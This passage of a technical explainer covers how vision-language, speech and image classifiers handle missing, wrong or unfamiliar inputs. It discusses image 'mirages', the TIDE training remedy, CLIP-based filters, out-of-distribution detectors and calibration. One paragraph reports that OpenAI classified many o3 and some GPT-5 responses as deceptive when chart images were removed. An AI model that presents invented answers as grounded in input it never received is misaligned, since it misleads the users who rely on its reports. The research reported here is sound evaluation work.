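| 50% | 0.693 |
| 90% | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0.056 |

In the last row, learning to read X-rays would reduce the loss by only 0.056, although the model that ignores them misses every fracture.

The second proposition concerns missing images. Training questions normally come with the right image, so questions without one do not affect the loss, just as the airplane did not affect the pet classifier's loss. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the model averages over the images that usually accompany such a question, which is roughly the same as answering for the most likely image. In the notation used for the scanner, $r$ is a question without an image and $\pi(r)$ is the same question with the most likely image. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain why mirages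 so often include diseases.

The second proposition probably explains more than the first. In the ten subject areas the researchers studied, images improved accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, so in some areas training strongly rewards using the image. But even a model that reads images well has not been trained to respond when one is missing. How it fills the gap is still an assumption.

Some developers train models on tasks with missing inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes rewarding a model for reporting that it could not complete a task, including questions whose images had been removed. When questions about scientific charts came without the charts, OpenAI classified 9 per cent of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 87 per cent for the earlier model o3. But Asadi and colleagues still found frequent mirages in GPT-5. The two tests used different questions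 and scoring rules, so it is unclear how far the training carried over to other kinds of image.

### Training on missing and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues developed a remedy called TIDE, which adds the missing kinds of example to the training data. The model sees each of 3,000 questions four times:

- with the right image;
- with a black image;
- with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray;
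- with an image of a different kind, such as a street scene.

The model learns to answer in the first case and to say that the image does not support an answer in the other three. Before this, a separate stage trains it to match each question with its own image rather than with any of four others.

The researchers applied TIDE to ten open models, training some of them more than once, and tested them on 1,000 new questions. They also counted an answer based on a black or wrong image as a mirage. Such images led to mirages in 45.0 to 88.2 per cent of cases before training, depending on the model, and in 2.9 to 18.1 per cent after it. Human labels confirmed only about 60 per cent of the mirages flagged by the automatic judge, so the true rates are probably lower.

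To find out which examples mattered, they retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples, using only the second stage. The first three numeric columns give the share of responses that were mirages.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
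| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The second row supports this explanation, because more training on correct images alone made mirages much more common. Training the model to decline unanswerable questions helped little when the images were always correct, and the model had to be trained on examples of the particular fault.

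The benefit of the matching stage is less clear. On its own, it raised the mirage rate in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0 to 72.6 per cent. The researchers prove that a contrast between right and wrong images rules out models that ignore the image, but in practice they used a different version of that contrast. When they trained with the version in the proof, the mirage rate stayed near its original level.

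The main drawback of TIDE is false abstention, where the model declines to answer about a valid image. Over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the false abstention rate rose from 2.6 to 14.8 per cent on average, and individual runs ranged from 3.5 to 25.0 per cent. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, reduced mirages to 2.9 per cent but abstained on 44.3 per cent of valid images. Developers can adjust the balance between false abstentions and mirages after training. Making one version of Qwen less likely to abstain cut its false abstentions from 29.2 to 10.0 per cent and raised mirages from 6.0 to 10.3 per cent.

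Wrong images of the right kind remained the hardest, and still produced mirages 24.4 per cent of the time across the same four runs, compared with 0.4 per cent for black images and 3.5 per cent for images of a different kind. A model can recognise a black image without reading the question, and a street scene is obviously unsuitable for a question about lungs, but another chest X-ray differs from the right one only in its details. People found these cases difficult too, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 with black images. Some mix-ups cannot be detected from the picture. "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" makes sense for any chest X-ray, so a hospital has to check the patient's identity to discover that it sent the wrong one.

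### Checking the image before releasing an answer

A separate program can compare the image with the question and block the answer if the two do not match. This also works with commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter, built using CLIP, which represents images and text as embeddings in the same space.

CLIP divides an image into small patches and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the filter measures how similar the ten best-matching patches are to the question. If the image fits the question, this similarity usually rises in the later layers. The filter combines this rise and the whole image's similarity to the question into a score, and blocks the answer if the score is too low.

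The researchers tested 14 models on questions with right, wrong and black images. Their mirage rate is the share of all inputs where a model answered despite a black or wrong image. Only three quarters of the inputs had such an image, so a model that always answered would score 75 per cent. Multiplying the rate by 4/3 gives the share of inputs with black or wrong images that the model answered, which is how Ahmed and colleagues report their results.

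| | Share of all inputs | Share of invalid inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 57.3–75.0% | 76.4–100% |
| Filter alone | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Filter combined with other signals | 5.9–7.2% | 7.9–9.6% |

The other signals include the model's own judgement of whether the image fits. The rates without a filter may be too high, because the judge looked only for expressions of uncertainty and so would count an accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage.

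The filter alone classified 83.5 per cent of inputs correctly. Of the 16.5 per cent it got wrong, 7.5 points were invalid inputs that it accepted. If the other 9 points were all valid images that it rejected, it rejected 36 per cent of valid images, since these made up a quarter of the inputs. The same calculation gives about 21 per cent for the most accurate combined version. These are upper limits, but they suggest that filtering has a drawback similar to TIDE's.

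Ahmed and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A filter based on another image-and-text model, SigLIP, allowed mirages for 6.0 per cent of invalid images, the same as TIDE, with slightly fewer false abstentions. But a filter can only remove answers, not improve them as training can, and the filtered model answered 38.4 per cent of questions with valid images correctly, compared with 45.4 per cent for the trained one.

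Neither approach solves the problem of similar images. On chest X-rays from one large collection, the score used by Miah and colleagues was no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another.

### Videos that do not show the answer

In ordinary use, a video may be the right one but not show the answer, because an object is hidden, too blurred to identify or outside the recorded period. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,721 questions about 598 short videos. The table shows how often two recent commercial models declined to answer when the prompt did not mention that they could.

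| What the model received | GPT-6.1 Terra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 5.2% | 15.8% |
| A blank video | 73.0% | 43.0% |
| An unrelated video | 58.9% | 66.8% |
| The right video, without the answer | 47.9% | 39.4% |

The first and last rows use the same 631 unanswerable questions, and the middle rows use 200 questions that the original videos answer. On a smaller set of unanswerable questions with the right video, the models declined to answer only 40.0 and 27.0 per cent. They were better at detecting an obviously faulty video than a normal one that lacked the answer. Both declined least often when there was no video, so a good result with blank inputs does not show that a model will detect a missing input.

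Some videos contain clues that narrow down the answer without settling it. In one, a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside some finished flooring, and the question asks what work comes next. The finished part suggests an answer, so the researchers wanted a response such as "probably", followed by the guess and the clue. On average, the ten models gave an answer that fitted the clues for 76.8 per cent of these questions. They presented it as a guess for only 1.1 per cent of the questions and stated almost all the other answers as fact.

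The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same questions, one to decline whenever the evidence was incomplete and the other to guess cautiously when there were clues. They tested both with a prompt that allowed an answer, a guess or a refusal.

| | Before training | Trained to decline | Trained to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable guesses when there were clues | 1.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
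| Refusals when there were clues | 51.3% | 91.6% | 30.8% |
| Refusals when the video showed the answer | 2.7% | 15.7% | 2.1% |

Training the model to guess did not increase false abstentions, but it made the model hedge some answers even when the video showed the answer clearly. The share of answerable questions that received a definite, correct answer fell from 89.3 to 84.4 per cent. TIDE trains the model only to answer or decline, which may partly explain why it declines so many valid images.

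### Invented speech and mislabelled pictures

Speech recognisers can make a similar substitution during silence. OpenAI's Whisper writes each piece of a transcript from the sound and the text it has already written. When a speaker pauses, the sound provides little guidance, but the program can still produce a fluent sentence, and someone who reads only the transcript cannot tell that it was invented. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found entire invented phrases or sentences in about 1 per cent of transcripts, and 38 per cent of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence. Inventions were more common for people who paused for longer, as many people with the language disorder aphasia do.

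Image generators can receive a complete request and still produce an image that doesn't match it. Those that rely on an embedding of the request may have the same trouble with negation and numbers as embedding search. For example, a request for "a street without cars" may produce a street with cars.

Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* describes requests for pictures with labelled parts, such as a hand with the palm, thumb, wrist and pointer finger marked. GPT-5 produced good drawings with absurd labels, and when one user asked for corrections, the drawing got worse. These are anecdotes, so they give no failure rate. The post asks why the system does not politely decline to label pictures. Someone using the picture to learn the parts of a hand could not tell that the labels were wrong.

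## Detecting inputs from outside the training distribution

A system that could recognise an unsupported input could return an error instead of a substitute. The filters that compare an image with a question recognise one kind of unsupported request. For classifiers, researchers have developed dozens of more general programs, called *out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors*, which are meant to recognise any input from outside the training distribution.

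### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\gamma$. A high score means the input appears similar to the training data. If $s(x) < \gamma$, the detector flags the input as out-of-distribution (OOD), and the surrounding software can withhold the label or ask a person to check. Otherwise, the user receives the label.

Developers have plenty of in-distribution inputs but rarely have a representative sample of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They therefore tend to choose a threshold that a fixed share of in-distribution inputs will pass, often 95 per cent. This determines the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags by mistake, but not the share of OOD inputs it misses.

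The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the classifier's confidence in its chosen label:

$$s(x)=\max_k p_k.$$

The rule that sends a photograph to a human when confidence is below 0.9 is a detector of this kind. It needs almost no extra computation, because the classifier computes these probabilities anyway.

The *energy* score uses the logits directly:

$$s(x)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

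Logits of 4 and 1 give the same confidence as logits of −3 and −6, but the energy scores are 4.05 and −2.95. The score is based on the idea that a familiar image should strongly activate at least one label. But an unfamiliar image can also do this, and in networks whose logits grow with distance from the training data, the score can grow with it.

Two other common scores use the features $h(x)$ that the last layer turns into logits. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the features are from the average for the nearest class, relative to how much they normally vary:

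$$s(x)=-\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the features for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which measures how widely the features spread within classes. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1. An input that differs from the nearest class average by 10 in only the first feature has a distance of $10^2/100 = 1$. If it differs by 10 in only the second, the distance is $10^2/1 = 100$. Large differences therefore add little to the distance if they are common in the training data.

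The *k-nearest-neighbour* score is the distance to the $k$-th closest training example, with a minus sign:

$$s(x)=-\lVert h(x)-h_{(k)}\rVert.$$

Nearest-neighbor detection works like embedding search, except that the program uses the distance to the match and discards the match itself. The method makes no assumption about the shape of each class, but it has to store many training examples.

### What the two usual measures mean

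Researchers mostly report two measures of how well a detector works. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. *FPR@95* is the false positive rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ordinary, when the threshold lets 95 per cent of ordinary inputs pass. A lower value is better.

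Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 60 per cent.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| OOD inputs | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 535 | 9,465 | 10,000 |

Of the 535 flagged inputs, 40 are OOD, or about one in thirteen. The other 60 OOD inputs are not flagged and receive a label like any other input. If half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the same detector would flag 2,250 inputs, of which 2,000, or 89 per cent, would be OOD. The usefulness of the flags therefore depends on how common OOD inputs are as well as on FPR@95.

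AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but a working system uses just one, so the detector with the higher AUROC may not be the better one in use. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compares a new detector with 16 others on five image classifiers, two for CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and three for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). On one ImageNet classifier, a variant of Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.841 and missed 63.6 per cent of OOD images at the 95 per cent threshold. ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the logits, had a lower AUROC, 0.818, but missed only 57.7 per cent.

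### Training with unfamiliar examples

The ordinary training loss takes no account of what a classifier does with an airplane. *Outlier exposure* changes this by adding a collection of outside examples to the training data and rewarding the classifier for being uncertain about them. With $K$ labels, the loss becomes

$$\underbrace{-\log p_y(x)}_{\text{ordinary example}}\;+\;\alpha\,\underbrace{\Bigl(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Bigr)}_{\text{outside example}},$$

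averaged over the examples of each kind, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when every label has the same probability. A classifier of cats and dogs would therefore learn to give a training airplane a probability of 0.5 for each label, and a rule based on confidence could then flag it.

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a classifier that sorts small images into ten classes. It improved detection for most collections of images from new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from the training photographs. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and by more than 10 per cent on images of familiar classes under covariate shift, such as photographs with added noise or fog. The training had lowered the classifier's confidence on a wide range of images, including some it could otherwise have labelled correctly. The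 experiment used one type of network and one set of outside examples, so the size of the drop in accuracy may not be typical.

Developers can also add an "other" class, trained on outside examples. Unlike outlier exposure, this lets the classifier represent the answer "none of these". In another experiment, the same researchers trained a classifier with the labels "keyboard" and "porcupine", using images of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but often failed with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. RoBERTa's "out of scope" label had a similar weakness.

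An "other" class can work well when the unsupported inputs resemble one another and developers can collect them in advance. It suits a factory camera that sometimes photographs an empty conveyor belt, but is poorly suited to a car on a public road, where each unfamiliar input may be different.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Their probabilities are easy to average, and the spread between them gives information that one network lacks. If $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then

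$$H(\text{average of the predictions}) = \text{average of their } H + \text{disagreement}.$$

Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.056, so the remaining 0.637 comes from their disagreement. This suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the input. If both networks had given 0.5, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero, as might happen with a blurred photograph that nobody could label.

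Li and colleagues object that disagreement among networks reflects a shortage of data. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, the networks would all learn the same parameters and stop disagreeing, so disagreement could not reveal that an airplane is neither. They tested this on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a statistical approximation to an ensemble that varied only the last layer. As the training data grew, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network.

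This argument is most convincing for a last layer, because enough data can determine its parameters. Whole networks can agree on every training photograph and still give different outputs for an airplane, so their disagreement does not necessarily vanish. But disagreement is not a reliable warning, since the groups of networks that Rocha and colleagues tested were sometimes confidently wrong.

### Why a low likelihood is ambiguous

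A *generative model* learns how probable the inputs themselves are. It assigns each input a likelihood $p(x)$, and a detector can flag those with a low value. This seems closer to the purpose than a classifier's confidence, but a detector needs to know whether $x$ is more likely to have come from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

and the ordinary data provide only the denominator.

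Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with ordinary values from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model with its centre correctly at 0 flags values that are far from 0 in either direction. A model with its centre wrongly placed far to the left, for example at −10, effectively flags high values only. The second model describes the ordinary data badly but detects the OOD values better. If the OOD values are centred on −2 instead, the result is very different:

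| Centre of the model | AUROC, OOD values centred on 2 | AUROC, OOD values centred on −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| −10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The wrong model is the better detector only when the OOD values happen to lie on the side it is biased against. Someone who doesn't know where those values will lie has good reason to prefer the accurate model. The example still shows that a model can describe the ordinary data better without being a better detector.

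Likelihood also depends on details that may not matter to the user. If a training set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but 10 cat breeds and 1,000 dog breeds, a model that learns how common each breed is would rate a typical dog 100 times less likely than a typical cat, although both are ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues found that a generative model trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting close-up pictures of textures as outside its training distribution, because it could often reconstruct them accurately without having trained on them. It detected nature photographs reasonably well.

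### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues conclude from such failures that most detectors are designed to measure the wrong thing. Maximum softmax probability and energy measure how uncertain the classifier is about which of its labels to choose. Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours measure how unusual the input's features are. An OOD input can produce neither uncertainty nor unusual features, and an ordinary input can produce either.

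One network, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, labelled images of those classes with 95 per cent accuracy. But its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, so Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from images of the three classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labelled real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

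Confidence-based detectors can also mistake ordinary images for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of the dataset's classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, so a classifier may reasonably be uncertain which label to choose. Confidence-based scores distinguished these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of about 0.6.

The researchers tested 14 ImageNet models on three OOD collections. At the 95 per cent threshold, maximum softmax probability missed 66.5 per cent of OOD images on average, and three other scores based on the logits each missed more than 60 per cent. The worked case above, which missed 60 of 100 OOD inputs, is therefore slightly better than average. Larger models did better. On images from new classes that resembled ImageNet's, a small network, ResNet-18, missed 83.2 per cent, while the largest model missed 56.2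 per cent.

The researchers also tested how much of the error better scores could remove. They trained a second program on a classifier's features to separate ordinary inputs from OOD ones, using labelled examples of both. Real detectors do not have such examples of OOD inputs, so the researchers treated the program's remaining error as the lowest that a better score could reach. For images of new classes that resembled ImageNet's, this error (one minus AUROC) was more than 5 per cent, even with features from the largest model. Some scores might still do better, because the program could draw only a flat boundary between the two groups, while Mahalanobis distance can draw curved ones.

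The experiment also found a large error that a better score could, in principle, remove. When the researchers used examples of the OOD images to select the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But a selection that helped with one OOD collection made detection worse on others. The features often contain the information needed for detection, but developers can't tell which combinations to use until they know what kind of OOD input will arrive.

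### What newer scores recover

If the information is in the features, a better general-purpose score might find more of it. The detector that Yang and colleagues propose, CORE, uses a part of the features that the chosen label's logit ignores. Let $w$ be the weights from which the last layer computes that logit. CORE splits the features $z$ into a part along $w$ and a remainder:

$$z_{\parallel}=\frac{z\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w, \qquad z_{\perp}=z-z_{\parallel}.$$

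Suppose the weights for "cat" are (1, 0), those for "dog" are (−1, 0), and cats typically have features near (5, 3). An unfamiliar animal with features (5, −3) has the same logits as a typical cat, 5 and −5, so its confidence and energy scores are also the same. But the remainder is (0, 3) for the cat and (0, −3) for the other animal. CORE measures how closely the direction of the remainder matches the average for the predicted class, puts this similarity and the energy score on a common scale, and adds them.

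| Detector | Average AUROC | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.792 | 71.0% |
| Energy | 0.806 | 66.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.745 | 77.5% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.727 | 75.6% |
| CORE | 0.849 | 59.2% |

CORE had the highest average AUROC and came first on three of the five classifiers. The comparison puts the nearest-neighbour detector at a disadvantage, because for ImageNet the researchers gave every detector only about 1 per cent of the training images. On one classifier, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC was 0.448 with that sample and 0.778 with all the images. The smaller sample barely lowered CORE's AUROC, because CORE needs only an average direction for each class.

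CORE improves detection but still missed 59.2 per cent of OOD images on average. It also cannot detect an unfamiliar input whose features match those of a familiar class. If the unfamiliar animal had features of (5, 3), for example, both parts would match those of a cat. CORE therefore reduces the error that Li and colleagues consider removable in principle, but it does not answer their main objection.

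Another approach is to use a model that has learned about far more than the listed classes. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat", and a detector can use the highest probability as its score. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) computed this score at several layers of CLIP instead of only the last, and averaged the results. The best layers differed between collections, so they chose the combination whose scores for ordinary images were most concentrated. On ImageNet, average FPR@95 fell from 45.6 to 29.0 per cent for one version of CLIP and from 42.3 to 30.7 per cent for another. For the second version, however, FPR@95 on photographs of scenes rose from 37.4 to 45.6 per cent. Combining layers made little difference in image models trained only to assign labels.

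Broad training makes detection tests harder to interpret, because the model may have already seen the classes meant to be unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that detection improved suddenly among models whose pretraining included a larger version of ImageNet, the source of one of their out-of-distribution test sets. Such a test doesn't show how well a model will detect something new to it, though the earlier exposure does benefit people using the model.

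No single score is best at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs in every setting. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores across several training methods. On VGG-13, an older type of image network, energy and the largest logit did best when the OOD images resembled the training data. Scores based on the arrangement of the features became more competitive as the images grew less similar. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, the best scores often measured how poorly a compressed description of the training features reproduced an image's features.

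Developers seldom know which OOD inputs to expect, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose detection scores from the network alone. Their program uses measurements such as how tightly the features of each class cluster. They trained it on VGG-13 networks, then used it to produce shortlists of scores for ResNet-18, a different type of network. They measured how far the best score on each shortlist fell short of the best of all 22 scores. This gap was 55 to 80 per cent smaller than the gap for the best single score used everywhere.

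That comparison favours the shortlists, which contained about eight scores and were judged by the best one. The shortfall was 36 to 65 per cent smaller than with random shortlists of the same size. On vision transformers and ImageNet models, the program did about as well as a random shortlist. A developer would still have to choose one score from the eight.

### When the test is at fault

Some apparent failures come from the test itself. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector for scanned documents whose AUROC was 0.326, well below random guessing. The test treated memos as outside the training distribution, but the classifier's training data and the detector's examples of ordinary documents both included memos, so the detector correctly rated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the classifier, the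 AUROC rose to 0.911.

This correction does not refute Li and colleagues, because the dogs in their test were absent from training. Across 19 corrected settings, programs trained on labelled OOD examples still outperformed every ordinary detector, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. The gap varied greatly. For the memos, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937, compared with 0.985 for the program trained on labelled examples. In a test of text classifiers with online discussions about Apple hardware, ordinary detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, compared with 0.882 for the program trained on labelled examples.

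### Which shifts detectors catch

Researchers usually expect far OOD inputs to be easier to detect than near ones. The results for CORE partly support this:

| Classifier | OOD images | Usual grouping | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | A difficult set of similar classes (SSB-Hard) | Near | 0.831 |
| ImageNet | Hand-checked images of new classes (NINCO) | Near | 0.909 |
| ImageNet | Photographs of places | Far | 0.850 |
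| ImageNet | Textures | Far | 0.914 |
| ImageNet | Nature photographs | Far | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 | Animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.774 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Far | 0.895 |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | 0.762 |

Detection was excellent for nature photographs, but handwritten digits were harder to detect than new animals and vehicles, even though a person would find the digits much easier to tell apart from the training images. Here, too, the network's measure of similarity can differ from the user's.

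A small change to an otherwise ordinary image can be especially hard to detect, and the colour of the change may matter. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs without ink marks, then tested whether detectors would flag photographs with ink on the skin. For Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

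Most of the 40 detectors the researchers tested did worse when the mark differed in colour from the part of the image that the classifier relied on. On the photographs with real ink or colour charts, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for detectors that used the network's features and 1.5 points for those that relied mainly on confidence. To rule out other differences between the photographs as the cause, the researchers recoloured the charts digitally, and most detectors still did worse with the dissimilar colours.

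The researchers also tested the explanation directly with chest X-rays, in which the heart appears bright. Detectors found bright squares added to the images more easily than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, the detectors found dark squares more easily. A detector's success therefore depends partly on which features its classifier has learned to use.

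Mahalanobis distance may miss ink because colour already varies widely among skin photographs. The distance gives little weight to changes along directions with high variance, like the feature with a variance of 100 in the example above, so even a large colour change caused by ink may add little to it. These errors matter because the classifier's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on photographs with black ink and by 20 points on those with purple ink.

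Training with random colour changes did not reliably help, and strong changes reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 percentage points. Removing the five directions in the features that best distinguished similar from dissimilar colours worked better. Anthony and colleagues found these directions using photographs with colour charts, and removing them also narrowed the gap between red and black ink. But finding them required out-of-distribution examples of a related kind, so developers would still need to know in advance what to look for.

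Some shifts can be detected without analyzing the image. A hospital can learn from its records that a scan came from a new machine, and a range check can catch many laboratory values entered in the wrong units. Ink on the skin leaves no such record, so it can only be detected from the image.

### What theory can guarantee

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied whether any method could learn to detect OOD inputs from ordinary examples. They derived a necessary condition for this and proved that it is impossible in several settings, but they note that some of the assumptions behind the proofs may not hold in practice.

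In the bell-curve example above, the ordinary examples are the same whether the OOD values are centred on 2 or on −2, so a method that learns only from ordinary examples must produce the same detector in both cases. That detector cannot be the best in both, because the best one flags high values in the first case and low values in the second. If ordinary and OOD inputs never overlapped, this particular conflict would disappear, because one detector could accept all the ordinary values and reject everything else.

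Whether a detector can be learned also depends on the strength of the guarantee required. In learning theory, a *uniform* guarantee requires one number of training examples to be enough for every problem of a given kind, while a *non-uniform* guarantee lets the number depend on the problem. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that in several cases where a uniform guarantee is impossible, a non-uniform one is possible, and they provide algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. A developer may still not know how many examples a particular problem needs. The theory therefore doesn't rule out useful detectors, but it gives no reason to expect one that works for every kind of OOD input.

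### Detectors in safety-critical systems

Engineers who build self-driving vehicles or medical robots often have to present a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument covers only the conditions they designed the system for, called its *operational design domain*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how a detector can monitor a working system and warn when the assumptions in the safety case no longer hold.

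This domain can differ from the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a program that recognises traffic signs for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, so the safety case doesn't cover it. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the program may not have learned it because the training data contained too few examples. The program may also have failed to learn a third sign that was in the training data, because of how the developers trained the model. A detector based on distance from the training data might flag the first two signs but pass the third, since the data included images like it.

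The car also needs a safe response to each warning. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying in advance what the system should do immediately and how engineers should investigate and correct the cause. The software in the Tempe crash had no safe response to objects it labelled "other", which it treated as stationary.

False alarms limit how cautious that response can be. If a camera takes 10 pictures a second and 5 per cent of ordinary pictures trigger a warning, the system will give one false warning every two seconds on average. A car cannot brake each time, so its engineers could make the detector less sensitive, which would let more OOD inputs pass, or require several warnings in a row, which would delay the response. Uber's one-second delay before braking was a compromise of this kind.

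## Confidence scores when the data change

Developers can measure and correct a model's confidence on familiar data, but the correction may not hold once the data change. If confidence fell by the right amount whenever inputs became unfamiliar, the software could act on confident answers and send the rest to a person, without a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

### Measuring and correcting confidence

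The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(S_b)-\mathrm{conf}(S_b)\bigr|.$$

Here $S_b$ is the set of predictions in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of predictions. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 600 photographs and a confidence of 0.6 to another 400. It labels 85 per cent of the first group and half of the second correctly. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

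Confidence scores can be uninformative even when the ECE is low. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that a program can be perfectly calibrated by always stating the base rate. If 70 per cent of the photographs show cats, a program that ignores the photographs and always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0.

*Temperature scaling* corrects confidence after training. The developer sets aside $n$ labelled examples that the model did not train on and finds the constant $T$ that makes the average loss on them smallest:

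$$T^*=\arg\min_{T>0}\;-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}.$$

The software then divides the logits of every later input by $T^*$. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With logits of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.82. The highest logit stays the highest, so the predicted labels and the accuracy do not change.

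### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with two labels assigns 0.9 confidence to each of 1,000 familiar inputs and is right on 900 of them. Its ECE is 0, and the best temperature is 1. It then receives 200 foreign inputs, assigns 0.9 confidence to each and gets them all wrong. Accuracy falls to 900/1,200, or 75 per cent, and the ECE rises to 0.15. The temperature stays at 1 because the developer fitted it on the familiar data, which have not changed.

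A developer who had labels for the mixture and counted every foreign answer as wrong would choose a temperature of 2. This halves the difference between the logits, from $\ln 9$ to $\ln 3$, and lowers the confidence to 0.75.

| Inputs | Share right | Gap when $T=1$ | Gap when $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar | 90% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 200 foreign | 0% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| All 1,200 | 75% | 0.15 | 0 |

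With a temperature of 2, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the mixture as a whole, but it is underconfident on the familiar inputs and far too confident on the foreign ones. If the share of foreign inputs changes, the overall gap returns. Calibration is an average over a particular distribution of inputs, so it doesn't establish how reliable any single answer is. A rule that sends a case to a doctor when confidence is below 0.8 would send none of the 1,200 at the first temperature and all of them at the second.

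### Temperature scaling under clouds

Calibration can fail when the data change. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large comparison of methods on shifted data. According to Lehmann and colleagues, the comparison showed that temperature scaling worked on familiar data but frequently failed under even moderate shift.

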